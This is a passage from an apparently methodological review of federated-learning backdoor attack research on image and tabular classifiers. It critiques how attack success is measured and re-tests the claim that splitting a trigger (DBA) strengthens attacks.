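The problem in Neurotoxin's code affects how attack success is measured. A model can memorise the poisoned examples it trained on, so testing on those examples doesn't show whether the trigger works on new ones. For example, if a model gives the attacker's answer for 95% of the poisoned examples it has seen and 70% of new ones, it would score 95% on a test set of seen examples and 82.5% on one with half of each.

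Reusing the data could also make a backdoor seem to last longer, because a backdoor with a higher starting score usually takes longer to fall below the 50% threshold used in the Neurotoxin paper. If both attacks used the same test data, the paper's comparison with an ordinary attack is less affected than its absolute figures. The comparison could still be skewed, because the two attacks may lead the model to memorise different amounts.

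For text, some overlap between training and test data is unavoidable. If attackers want the model to complete one fixed sentence in a certain way, that sentence has to appear in both. The surrounding text in the test data should still be new.

### Mistakes in re-tests

Researchers who rewrite an attack or defence can introduce new errors. In their 2026 study of distributed backdoors, Lian and colleagues initially mishandled batch-normalisation statistics, which broke their tests of defences on CIFAR-10.

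Batch normalisation standardises signals inside a network, much as the earlier formula standardises its input. For a signal $x$, a batch-normalisation layer computes

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the signal's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the model's errors. The network measures $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on each batch of training images and keeps running averages of them, called the batch-normalisation statistics, to use at test time.

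Software usually stores the statistics alongside the learned parameters. If the code computes a client's update by subtracting one whole model from another, the update also includes the change in the statistics. A defence that processes this combined update can go wrong in several ways.

Clipping can mislead when the code limits the combined change in the learned parameters and the model's statistics. Suppose the learned parameters have changed by a length of 2, the statistics have changed by 20, and the server allows a maximum of 3. The combined length is about 20.1, so the server shrinks everything by a factor of 6.7. This reduces the learned change to 0.3, even though it was already within the limit. Honest clients and attackers would then both teach the model very little, which could make clipping look like an excellent defence.

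Noise can cause a more obvious error by making a variance negative. If a signal has a variance of 0.0004 and the server adds noise of −0.0005, the formula involves the square root of a negative number. The statistics also reflect the images a client holds, which can make it harder for defences that compare updates to distinguish poisoned data from unusual data.

Lian and colleagues corrected the error, repeated all their CIFAR-10 defence runs and reported the new results. When four attackers used the complete trigger, clean accuracy in the corrected runs was between 81.5% and 86.6%, depending on the defence, so the models were working. The correction does not settle how the server should combine the statistics. If it averages them across all clients, those the defence has rejected keep some influence on the model.

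Low clean accuracy without an attack can indicate a problem, but not its cause. Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch under several defences with no attackers present. Accuracy was 74.8% with FedAvg but 10.2% with FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. FoolsGold may do that much harm in this setting, or the implementation may contain a mistake. Running the original FoolsGold code on the same data would help determine which explanation is correct.

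Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may have bugs, such as wrong trigger positions or brightness, errors in training trigger generators, and poor settings for FLAME's clustering. Their paper also contains at least one contradiction. The text puts the edge-case attack's ASR below 20% under Multi-Krum, but the accompanying table gives 35.4%.

Researchers who re-test an attack can also disagree about what the original does. Lian and colleagues say their version of Neurotoxin differs from the original because it uses the previous change in the shared model instead of benign data. But the published algorithm also uses the previous change, and Dao and colleagues' description of the attack doesn't match that algorithm either. This may be because Neurotoxin's paper and code differ and later researchers followed different ones. Lian and colleagues' version did worse than a plain single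 attacker, and they warn that it may underperform the tuned original.

### Settings and logs that nobody can check

Even when the code is correct, readers sometimes can't tell what the researchers ran. Lian and colleagues examined the use of DBA as a baseline in fifteen papers, only one of which specifies whether the attackers enlarged their updates. That choice can decide the result, as shown by the contrast between enlarged and ordinary updates under Krum and clipping.

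Some papers contradict themselves. Lian and colleagues found inconsistent client counts and poisoning ratios in several of the attack studies they reviewed. The paper on SADBA, an attack that adapts DBA's triggers, describes inconsistently how the server samples clients. Lian and colleagues recorded such conflicts without guessing the right value, which is sensible because later readers would take a plausible guess for a fact.

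Chen and colleagues' preprint on TFLlib does not specify some attack settings. Anyone repeating the experiments has to guess these settings and compare the results with values read off a plot. A mismatch could mean that the original result was wrong, that the guess was wrong, or that the values read off the plot were imprecise.

Dao and colleagues refer readers to their online code for the full settings. The code can give more detail than a paper has room for, but it can also change after publication. Unless the paper identifies the exact version, a later reader may download different settings from those used to produce the published tables.

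Papers should also report failed runs. Lian and colleagues planned 510 runs for their main experiment, of which 490 finished, and later added 190 and then 175 more. Their stated total of 875 is the sum of 510, 190 and 175, so it appears to include the 20 runs that didn't finish. The discrepancy is small, and readers can spot it only because the paper gives the separate counts.

A reconstructed benchmark from August 2026 lists the origin of each of its 500 results. Of these, 454 come from original logs, 36 from repaired runs and 10 from summaries. Others can recalculate a result from a log, but they have to take a summary on trust.

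Such a breakdown also shows how much errors in the weaker records could matter. For the share of the 500 results that exceed a given success rate, errors in the ten summaries could change the figure by at most two percentage points, and errors in all 46 results without original logs could change it by up to 9.2 points. A comparison between two methods could still depend entirely on one of the ten summaries.

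### What a release needs

Repeating an experiment takes more than published code. Lian and colleagues released their code, settings, figure scripts, the results of each run, and reports of failures and departures from the plan. They also included unit tests, which check small parts of a program against known answers. Before the main runs, they fixed the settings and recorded a hash of the settings file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. They used OpenAI's Codex to help rewrite the attacks and defences, which makes the tests and logs more important, and then reviewed the code themselves.

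The initial release leaves out the trained models and detailed statistics on individual updates because the files were too large for the host. Both are planned for a later release. Without the models, anyone who wants to try another trigger or measure of success has to repeat the training first.

For others to repeat a backdoor experiment and investigate any difference, a release needs at least the following:

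- **A fixed version of all the code**, including the defences, the versions of the software libraries, and a licence that permits reuse. Qiao (2025), in *Code for the research "FTA"*, provides an example for another federated backdoor attack: an archived version 1 with its own permanent identifier and an MIT licence, which allows reuse.
- **The starting model and the clients' data splits.** Dao and colleagues began their CIFAR-10 attacks after 2,000 honest rounds, when the model had reached 74.01% accuracy. A newly trained model with the same accuracy could respond differently.
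- **Every attack setting**, including the attackers' data, learning rate, number of training passes and any enlargement of updates. The random seeds should be included too, since they determine which clients the server draws.
- **The trigger and the order of image processing**, with the mean, standard deviation and permitted range. For an optimised trigger, this means the final pattern or the network that generates it, plus the code used to find it.
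- **Separate lists of poisoned training and test examples**, so that others can check for overlap.
- **The treatment of batch-normalisation statistics**, both when a defence judges an update and when the server combines the accepted ones.
- **Logs for every round**, showing which clients took part, which updates the defence accepted, the ASR and the clean accuracy. Unfinished and repaired runs should be marked as such.
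- **The trained models and the scripts that turn logs into tables**, so that others can trace a published percentage back to the runs behind it.

The paper must still describe the method precisely enough for others to reimplement it without copying the code. Otherwise, any mistake in the code may carry over into every later test. A short set of shared test cases would help, such as a few small updates with known distances for DeepSight, or a white pixel whose standardised value anyone can calculate by hand.

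## How success is measured, for how long and over how many runs

Even with correct code, a single training run produces hundreds of attack success rates, because experimenters can test the model after every round. A results table has room for only one or two. Researchers select or average the rates in different ways, and their choice can change which attack looks strongest.

### Five summaries of one curve

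Let $a_t$ be the ASR after round $t$. The attack window ends with round $E$ and training ends with round $T$.

The simplest summary is the last-round ASR, $a_T$. Chen and colleagues object to this measure because learning the backdoor often conflicts with learning the main task, which makes the ASR swing from round to round. If it swings between 20% and 100%, the published figure depends on when the experimenter stopped.

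Dao and colleagues use three other measures:

$$M_{30}=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{t=E-29}^{E}a_t,\qquad H=\max_{t\le T}\,a_t,\qquad L=\#\{t>E:\ a_t>50\%\}$$

$M_{30}$ is the mean ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack window. It leaves out earlier rounds because a model needs time to learn a backdoor. $H$ is the highest ASR in any round, including rounds after the attack has stopped. $L$, the lifespan, is the number of rounds after the attack in which the ASR is above 50%. The original wording could also describe a count that stops the first time the ASR drops below 50%, which gives a lower number if the ASR later rises above 50% again.

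Chen and colleagues average over the last tenth of training and also report how much the ASR varies there:

$$\mathrm{BSA}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}a_t,\qquad \mathrm{BSV}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}\left(a_t-\mathrm{BSA}\right)^2},\qquad m=\frac{T}{10}$$

They call the second quantity a variance, but the formula gives a standard deviation. Their printed version also sums one more round than it divides by, so a steady ASR of 100% in a 500-round run would score 102%. The version above corrects this. An attack that stays at 60% and one that alternates between 20% and 100% both have a BSA of 60%, but their BSVs are 0 and 40 percentage points.

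The peak is the easiest of these measures to inflate, because running an experiment for longer can raise it but never lower it. If a model had a 1% chance of jumping above 90% in each round, independently of other rounds, it would do so at least once in 63% of 100-round runs and 99.8% of 600-round runs.

### An attack that scores both 11.3% and 100%

Dao and colleagues attacked for 300 rounds and then let honest clients train alone for another 300. For a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, three of the server rules they tested gave these results:

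| Server rule | Mean of last 30 attack rounds | Highest ASR | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
| RobustLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |

The trimmed mean is the worst of the three rules by the 30-round mean, RobustLR by the peak, and FedAvg by lifespan.

RobustLR checks, for each parameter, whether enough client updates point in the same direction, and reverses the server's step if they don't. The 11.3% figure shows that the trigger mostly failed near the end of the attack, but it doesn't cover earlier or later rounds. The 100% figure shows that after at least one round the model gave the target label to every triggered test image. It doesn't show when this happened, how long it lasted or whether the trigger caused it.

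If the ASR averaged 11.3% over 30 rounds, it can have been above 50% in at most six of them. Yet the lifespan means that it was above 50% in 97 later rounds, when only honest clients were training. The ASR must therefore have risen sharply around the time the attackers left or afterwards.

RobustLR might have caused this by reversing honest clients' corrections where clients disagreed, which would strengthen a real backdoor. Or the model might have broken down temporarily and given almost every input the target label. The other attacks make a breakdown more plausible, because all five that Dao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 peaked at exactly 100% under RobustLR, including DBA and the edge-case attack, which peaked at only 46.1% and 50.5% under FedAvg. Clean accuracy in the same rounds would help show which happened.

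### Clean accuracy at the same round

An attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with the same model's clean accuracy, whether the ASR is high or low. If the target label is "bird", a CIFAR-10 model that labels every picture "bird" has an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of 10%. A model that labels every picture "truck" is just as useless, but its ASR of 0% makes the defence look perfect.

In Dao and colleagues' runs without attackers, models trained with the RobustLR defence reached a clean accuracy of only 27.9%, so the defence can greatly reduce clean accuracy. But those models started from scratch, while the attacks began on a trained model, so 27.9% is not the clean accuracy at the peak.

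Chen and colleagues report both clean accuracy and ASR over the last tenth of training. This exposed a problem with DBA on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records. At one share of malicious clients, DBA reached a high BSA but clean accuracy collapsed, which the operator of a real system would probably notice.

Reporting ASR and clean accuracy from different rounds can mislead even when neither collapses. When Dao and colleagues attacked a tweet classifier, its clean accuracy fell by more than 3% at the start and gradually recovered. Reporting an early ASR with the final clean accuracy would make that attack look stealthier than it was.

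Experimenters can also test the same model on the same images without the trigger. If the model gives the target label to 95% of the triggered images and 94% of the untriggered ones, the trigger has almost no effect.

### The same trigger on an unpoisoned model

Testing a model without the trigger can show that the model is broken, but not whether the trigger would have worked without the poisoning. To check that, experimenters need to try the trigger on an unpoisoned model, and few results include this control.

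For a fixed patch, the control should usually be low. Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model misclassified about 26% of test images before the attack. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 2.9% of the images from other classes would get the target label without an attack. The patch's mean ASR of 5.1% under Krum is therefore closer to ordinary error than to a working backdoor.

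Optimised triggers are different, with success rates of up to 60% before any poisoning. Dao and colleagues compare them to universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that fool a normally trained model on many inputs.

The easiest control is to test the trigger just before the first poisoned update. However, the model keeps changing during the attack, and its weakness to the trigger may change too. A better control is to train a second model from the same starting point, with the same client data and the same clients selected in each round, but with the would-be attackers training honestly. The experimenter then tests the trigger on both models after the same rounds.

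The choice of trigger for the twin also matters. A trigger optimised against the poisoned model may do worse on the twin just because it was made for another model. A new trigger optimised against the twin with the same effort is a fairer baseline, because it shows what the attacker could have achieved without poisoning. Reporting both results would be best.

Lian and colleagues trained one unpoisoned model for 300 rounds in each configuration and tested it at eight points. The runs in a configuration share this model as a reference instead of each having its own. Sharing a reference matters less in their experiments, which use fixed triggers, than it would for A3FL or IBA.

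Suppose a trigger succeeds on 8,640 of 9,000 test images with the poisoned model and on 5,400 with the twin. A clear report would give the following figures:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| ASR on the poisoned model | 96% |
| ASR on the unpoisoned twin | 60% |
| Gain from poisoning | 36 percentage points |
| Success on the 3,600 images that the trigger did not fool in the twin | 90% |

The last row assumes that every image that fools the twin also fools the poisoned model, which the experimenter can check image by image. The 36 points are the gain from poisoning, not the exact size of the backdoor, because the poisoned model may also have learned to respond to the trigger on images it would have got wrong anyway.

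The control matters for persistence as well. If a trigger scores 60% without poisoning and honest training doesn't reduce that, it will stay above the 50% threshold indefinitely. Dao and colleagues report a lifespan of 299 rounds for IBA under FedAvg, almost the entire honest period. The backdoor may have lasted that long, or the trigger may have exploited a weakness the model already had, and the lifespan alone is not enough to tell which.

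### During the attack and after it

Lian and colleagues call success while poisoning continues "exposure" and reserve "persistence" for what remains afterwards. If $T_{\text{last}}$ is the last round in which the server included a malicious update, they define

$$\mathrm{ASR}\text{-}t=\mathrm{ASR}\left(w_{T_{\text{last}}+t}\right)$$

where only honest clients contribute during the $t$ rounds in between. ASR-100 is thus the success rate after 100 honest rounds. The notation is easy to confuse with Dao and colleagues' $\mathrm{ASR}_{30}$, their name for the mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

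The count should start from the last malicious update the server accepted, which can come well before the end of the attack window. If the server accepts a malicious update only once every 55 rounds, honest clients may already have been erasing the backdoor for dozens of rounds when the window closes.

Twelve of the nineteen studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed report no period in which only honest clients took part. A high ASR in those studies could mean that the backdoor is durable, or that attackers renewed it as fast as honest clients erased it. The other seven are hard to compare because they follow the backdoor for different lengths of time, such as 50, 100 or 120 rounds.

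Lian and colleagues' own experiments show how far exposure and persistence can diverge. Their 200-round random schedule and 20-round forced one, which deliver equally many poisoned updates on average, gave these results when all four attackers trained on the complete trigger:

| Data and network | Random: end of window | Random: 100 honest rounds later | Forced: end of window | Forced: 100 honest rounds later |
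|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 92.0% | 67.3% | 95.8% | 30.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 94.4% | 79.3% | 98.5% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 53.2% | 92.0% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 35.1% |

In all four rows, forced participation gave a higher ASR than the other schedule at the end of the attack but a lower one 100 rounds later. This may be because the other schedule builds up the backdoor over 200 mostly honest rounds, so the backdoor has already had to withstand honest training. A paper that stopped measuring at the end of the attack would wrongly favour forced participation for an attacker who wants the backdoor to last.

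Lifespan measures persistence, but the threshold discards a lot of information. Under FedAvg on CIFAR-10, the edge-case attack had a mean ASR of 46.6% near the end of the window and a lifespan of 0. Its lifespan would have been the same whether its ASR then stayed at 46% for 300 rounds or the backdoor vanished immediately. A lifespan of 299 in a 300-round test is only a lower limit, because the backdoor might have lasted longer had the test continued.

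Averages can also hide the decline. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) designed an attack that simulates several rounds of honest training and adjusts the poisoned update so that the backdoor survives them. They tested it on a server that limits the size of updates, with one attacker taking part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random. Training then continued without attackers until round 2,000.

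On CIFAR-10 with unevenly divided data, backdoor accuracy after the last attack averaged 73.8% for the new attack and 47.6% for an ordinary one. In the single plotted run, the ordinary attack retained a backdoor accuracy of only about 25% after the attack window, compared with about 65% for the new one. Some of the difference between 47.6% and 25% may be due to the choice of run. An average over 1,500 rounds also includes early success that has disappeared by the end. Reporting backdoor accuracy at fixed points, such as 0, 25, 50 and 100 honest rounds after the last attack, avoids this problem.

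Wen and colleagues also found that backdoors that form faster do not necessarily last longer. Simulating more future steps, up to 11, made the backdoor take hold faster, but simulating nine steps gave the highest accuracy at the end of training.

Whether exposure or persistence matters more depends on the attacker. A corrupt hospital can keep renewing its backdoor until the model is released, while a corrupt phone that has only one chance to insert a backdoor needs it to persist.

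### Why one run is not enough

Every run depends on chance. A random seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator, can determine the initial model, how the data are divided and which clients the server selects. Some attacks are so sensitive to these factors that they implant a strong backdoor in some runs and fail almost completely in others.

In one of Lian and colleagues' MNIST experiments, where each attacker trained on a piece of the trigger, the mean ASR over five seeds was 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 49.2 points. Results of 90%, 90%, 0%, 0% and 0% would give almost exactly those figures, although none of them is near 36%. Across this experiment and its forced-participation counterpart, seven of ten models did not reach an ASR of 80%.

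BSV measures variation between rounds of one run, so it cannot detect differences between seeds. An attack that settles at 90% success with some seeds and 0% with others can have a BSV close to zero in every run.

Reporting only the best run is especially misleading when an attack either implants the backdoor or fails. If such an attack works 60% of the time, the best of three runs will succeed 94% of the time. Lian and colleagues' review includes an attack, SATA, whose reported ASR of 86.7% after 100 honest rounds comes from the best of three runs. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by always plotting the first of their five seeds and reporting averages over all five, though they did not report the spread.

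Suppose researchers compare an old attack with a new one and run both with the same five seeds:

| Seed | Old attack | New attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 95% | +3 |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| 3 | 90% | 94% | +4 |
| 4 | 2% | 88% | +86 |
| 5 | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Mean | 38.2% | 57.6% | +19.4 |

In these paired runs, both attacks have the same starting model, data split and selection of clients for each seed. Without pairing, chance could reverse the result. For example, running the old attack with seeds 1 and 3 and the new one with seeds 2 and 5 would give 91% and 5.5%, which would make the old attack look far better.

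The mean gain of 19.4 points is misleading because almost all of it comes from seed 4, where only the new attack implanted a backdoor. The gain in the other four pairs averages less than 3 points. It is more accurate to say that the new attack implanted a backdoor in three runs instead of two, and gained 2 to 4 points in the other pairs.

The sign test asks how surprising it is that all the differences point the same way. If neither attack were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, like a coin toss. The chance that all five agree, in either direction, is

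$$p=2\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5=0.0625$$

If all five seeds agree, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, so five seeds can never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. Six agreeing seeds would give 0.031. If only four of five agree, the p-value is 0.375, which is very weak evidence. The test also ignores the size of the differences, so it treats an 86-point gain and a 2-point gain alike. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each seed along with the p-value.

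The figure of 0.0625 applies to a single comparison chosen in advance. Among 24 independent comparisons with no real differences, one or two would be expected to show five agreeing seeds by chance. Lian and colleagues' comparisons also share data and models, so they are not independent. Lian and colleagues therefore report the range of differences and how many seeds agree, and do not claim statistical significance. They chose their settings using a separate seed, so the reported runs did not influence those choices.

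Failed runs reduce the evidence further. In one of Lian and colleagues' comparisons, a single-attacker run produced invalid numbers, which left four pairs. Even when all four agree, the p-value is 0.125.

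## Re-testing the claim that splitting a trigger makes an attack stronger

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later activates the backdoor with the complete trigger. Xie and colleagues concluded in 2020 that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. Many later attacks build on this idea, and DBA has become a standard test for defences. But in the original experiments, the version with the split trigger also had more attackers than the version with the whole trigger. Two later teams gave both versions the same number of attackers, and neither found a general benefit from splitting.

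### Four attackers against one

On three image datasets, Xie and colleagues compared four attackers, each holding a quarter of the trigger, with one attacker who held all of it. On a dataset of loan records, they compared three attackers with one.

The DBA experiments kept the total number of altered pixels almost equal in an attempt to make the comparison fair. The CIFAR-10 trigger consists of four white bars of six pixels each, or 24 pixels. The single attacker adds all four bars to 5 images in each batch of 64, which alters 5 × 24 = 120 pixels. The four DBA attackers each add one bar to 5 images per batch, which together alters 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 pixels. But the four attackers also poison four times as many images and send the server four times as many poisoned updates.

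In the multi-shot experiments, all the attackers joined every round. With ten equally weighted clients, the DBA attackers supplied 40% of each average and the single attacker supplied 10%.

In the single-shot experiments, each attacker enlarged its update by a factor of 100. The server's learning rate was 0.1 and it divided by ten clients, so the net factor was

$$100\times\frac{0.1}{10}=1$$

Each poisoned update was large enough to replace the shared model with the attacker's own. On MNIST, the DBA attackers replaced it in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker only in round 18. The well-known result of 89% against 21% after fifty rounds therefore compares four replacements with one.

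The evidence that DBA evades defences has the same problem. Against FoolsGold, which gives similar updates less weight, DBA reached an ASR of 91.55% by round 30 on MNIST, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker. Xie and colleagues point to the attackers' combined weight, which averaged 3.98 for the four DBA attackers and 1.00 for the single one. Splitting the trigger may still have helped, because four clients using the same complete trigger might have sent more similar updates and been given less weight. Testing this would require a comparison with four such clients.

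RFA replaces the average with a geometric median. On MNIST, DBA's updates were between 1.03 and 1.48 from that median, and the single attacker's were 2.57 away. Smaller triggers may produce updates that are less unusual, but four attackers among ten clients also pull the median towards themselves, so the distances do not isolate the effect of splitting either.

A baseline with several attackers was already available. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had designed model replacement for one or more malicious clients, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several clients can share a complete trigger. This is also the comparison that matters to an attacker, because DBA requires more than one client, and anyone who controls several can choose whether to split the trigger among them or give each the complete one.

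Xie and colleagues partly addressed the issue in an appendix, where the single attacker injected its backdoor as many times as the DBA attackers did. The team first reduced the share of poisoned data in each batch to keep the total amount of poison similar. DBA then did better on MNIST and the loan data, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When the team instead used a smaller part of the attacker's data for each update, DBA lasted longer on all three image datasets.

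They considered the first version not entirely fair, because one client attacked several times while each DBA client attacked once. That objection is reasonable if the question is how easily an attacker can get selected. It matters less for whether splitting the trigger helps, and their own results on that question were mixed.

### Equal numbers of attackers

Dao and colleagues tested DBA against a fixed patch with the same share of malicious clients, 10%, and random participation. DBA's assembled trigger had as many pixels as the patch. With plain FedAvg, the complete trigger did much better:

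| Dataset and measure | Complete trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mean ASR over the last 30 attack rounds | 58.2% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10, lifespan in rounds | 263 | 0 |
| FEMNIST, mean ASR over the last 30 attack rounds | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| FEMNIST, lifespan in rounds | 48 | 0 |

This result and the original finding can both be correct, although Dao and colleagues say they directly contradict each other. Four attackers with pieces of the trigger could beat one attacker with the complete trigger and still lose to four attackers with the complete trigger. The equal pixel count also applies only to the assembled trigger. Each DBA attacker trained on images that contained just part of it, so the poisoned images carried a weaker signal.

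Dao and colleagues attribute the result to random sampling, which keeps the attackers from acting together. They report that DBA became stronger and more durable when they restored participation conditions like those in the original paper, but the appendix they cite contains no figures for this. Even with figures, an improvement over randomly sampled DBA would not show that splitting helps, because the extra poisoned updates from forced participation would also strengthen an attack that uses a complete trigger.

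### What earlier studies compared

Lian and colleagues checked nineteen studies of backdoor attacks by several cooperating clients and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers.

Some studies controlled other quantities. FCBA, a successor to DBA, gives each attacker a different combination of the four trigger pieces. It needs 14 attackers because 14 combinations contain at least one piece but not all four. The FCBA experiments matched DBA's number of pixels but not its number of attackers. SSRDBA, which gives attackers overlapping pieces, was compared with DBA at an equal trigger size. In one experiment, SSRDBA used 7 attackers and DBA used 12.

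The same gap appears in fifteen papers, eleven on defences and four on attacks, that Lian and colleagues checked for their use of DBA as a baseline. One deliberately included a complete-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, and three others happened to include one, but none presented it as a comparison with DBA. None of the fifteen tested whether a single piece of the trigger could activate the backdoor.

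The review could have missed a suitable comparison, because it relied mainly on searching three databases for a few set phrases and then following citations, and eight relevant reports were not available in full. The fifteen papers are a selected sample, so the counts do not give reliable percentages for the whole field.

### Separating the attackers from the split

Lian and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves, in a study with a total of 875 runs. For each random seed, they kept the clients, their data and the order of selection the same, and trained three main versions: one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers with the complete trigger, and four attackers with one piece each. If $a$ is the ASR and the subscript gives the number of attackers, then

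$$a_4^{\text{split}}-a_1^{\text{complete}}=\left(a_4^{\text{complete}}-a_1^{\text{complete}}\right)+\left(a_4^{\text{split}}-a_4^{\text{complete}}\right)$$

The left side is the kind of difference the original DBA paper reported. The first bracket on the right is the effect of adding attackers, and the second is the effect of splitting the trigger.

The main experiments used DBA's compact layout, with four short bars close together in the top left corner of the image. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, and the server used FedAvg with equal weights. The table shows mean ASRs over five seeds with random participation. The first figure in each cell is from the end of the 200-round attack window, and the second is from 100 honest rounds later.

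| Data and network | One attacker, complete trigger | Four attackers, complete trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network without convolutions | 86.7%, 81.6% | 99.3%, 97.5% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 41.5%, 18.4% | 92.0%, 67.3% | 36.0%, 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network without convolutions | 63.9%, 62.3% | 97.8%, 96.1% | 99.4%, 98.2% |
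| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 29.9%, 19.0% | 94.4%, 79.3% | 40.6%, 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5%, 17.2% | 87.0%, 53.2% | 86.4%, 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3%, 23.7% | 81.1%, 60.8% | 75.4%, 44.3% |

For ResNet-18 after 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces of the trigger achieved an ASR 26.4 percentage points higher than one attacker with the complete trigger. The gain came from adding three attackers, which raised the ASR by 36.0 points. Splitting the trigger then lowered it by 9.6 points. Without the middle column, which separates these two effects, the gain would seem to come from splitting.

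Adding attackers helped in every seed of all 30 comparisons, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. The smallest gain came on MNIST, where one attacker already reached about 92%, so there was little room for improvement. The largest came on Fashion-MNIST, with 14 attackers instead of one. With four attackers, the largest gain was 64.6 points.

Splitting the trigger had a much smaller effect when the split and unsplit versions had the same opportunity for tuning. The average change ranged from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 18.5. The 18.5-point gain came from a different arrangement of the pieces. With the compact layout, the largest gain was 12.5 points, on a simple network without convolutions.

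These experiments also test Dao and colleagues' explanation for DBA's weakness. When all four attackers joined every round of a shorter attack window, with the same average number of poisoned updates, the split trigger's disadvantage after 100 honest rounds shrank from 9.6 to 6.0 points on ResNet-18 and from 16.5 to 7.7 on VGG-11. Acting together seems to help a split trigger relative to a complete one, but not enough to make splitting worthwhile on CIFAR-10.

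### Matching updates or matching pixels

Even if both versions have four attackers, experimenters must still choose what else to keep equal. Lian and colleagues describe the attackers' budget using the number of attackers and four other quantities: the number of poisoned updates they send, the number of poisoned examples used to produce those updates, the updates' total weight in the server's average, and the total number of trigger pixels.

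In an update-matched comparison, the updates, examples and weight are equal. In a pixel-matched comparison, the updates and trigger pixels are equal. A split trigger has fewer pixels per image, so no comparison with a complete trigger can match both the examples and the pixels. For one attacker on CIFAR-10, the amounts in a batch of 64 images are:

| Version | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels per image | Total trigger pixels |
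|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Complete trigger, update-matched | 5 | 24 | 120 |
| Complete trigger, pixel-matched | About 1.25 on average | 24 | About 30 |

The choice of complete trigger for comparison can reverse the result. At the end of the attack window on ResNet-18, the split trigger was 0.6 points behind the update-matched complete trigger but 5.8 points ahead of the pixel-matched one. After 100 honest rounds, it was 9.6 points behind the update-matched trigger and 1.5 points behind the pixel-matched one.

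Update matching seems more relevant to a real attacker, who can usually put the complete trigger on every poisoned image as easily as part of it. Pixel matching helps answer the narrower question of whether the split trigger performs worse because its pieces are separate or because each image carries less of the trigger. The appendix experiment in which Xie and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned images came close to matching pixels. It also had equal numbers of updates, although they all came from one attacker.

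### DBA's own schedule

Lian and colleagues also reproduced DBA's single-shot schedule on CIFAR-10, with enlarged updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. All versions reached an ASR between 90% and 98% after the last injection, but differed more in how long the backdoor lasted.

After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of one attacker who had injected the complete trigger once, which reproduces the direction of the original result. But four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the single attacker. Both figures come from four seeds, because the single attacker's run failed on the fifth.

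They then let one attacker inject the complete trigger four times. Compared with four attackers using the complete trigger, this attacker was 3.5 points ahead at first and 6.1 points behind after 100 rounds. The split trigger (DBA) was 12.8 points behind the four attackers by then, so the single attacker finished about 6.7 points ahead of DBA. In this setting, the number of injections mattered more than the number of clients or pieces. The original appendix gives mixed support for this on CIFAR-10. The single attacker did better than DBA when each batch had a smaller share of poisoned images, but DBA lasted longer when each update used less of the attacker's data.

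The reproduction is partial. It matched the effective size of DBA's updates but used a learning rate of 0.01 for all clients, whereas the original used 0.1 for honest clients and 0.05 for attackers. It also did not cover MNIST, the dataset with the large gap (89% to 21%), where DBA kept its lead in both versions of the appendix experiment. Repeated injection may explain much of that gap too, but nobody has shown this on MNIST with DBA's original settings.

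### A misleading penalty on small networks

In the main experiments, splitting the trigger appeared to greatly weaken the attack on the small convolutional networks. On MNIST, four attackers reached an attack success rate of 92.0% with the complete trigger and 36.0% with pieces of it. Most of this difference came from how Lian and colleagues chose the attackers' training settings.

They considered two, four or six passes over each attacker's data and chose the smallest number that gave four attackers with the complete trigger an attack success rate of 90%. Two passes were enough for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and every version of the attack used the same number.

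Two passes were often too few for the network to learn the pieces. A piece has only 4 pixels on these datasets, compared with 16 for the complete trigger, so it probably takes more training to learn. When Lian and colleagues repeated the experiment with more passes, the penalty from splitting mostly disappeared. The table gives the split trigger's ASR minus the complete trigger's, in percentage points, first at the end of the window and then 100 honest rounds later.

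| Attackers' training passes | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −56.1, −38.3 | −53.8, −54.0 |
| 4 | −11.2, −2.4 | +0.3, +0.7 |
| 6 | +1.6, +8.7 | +0.8, +4.9 |

The MNIST results behind these averages varied widely between seeds. With four passes, the difference at the end of the window ranged from −69.7 to +6.8 points, because the split trigger still occasionally failed to implant a backdoor. With six passes, the difference after 100 honest rounds ranged from −21.9 to +21.3 points. The retest removes the evidence that splitting makes the attack much weaker on MNIST, but it does not establish that splitting helps.

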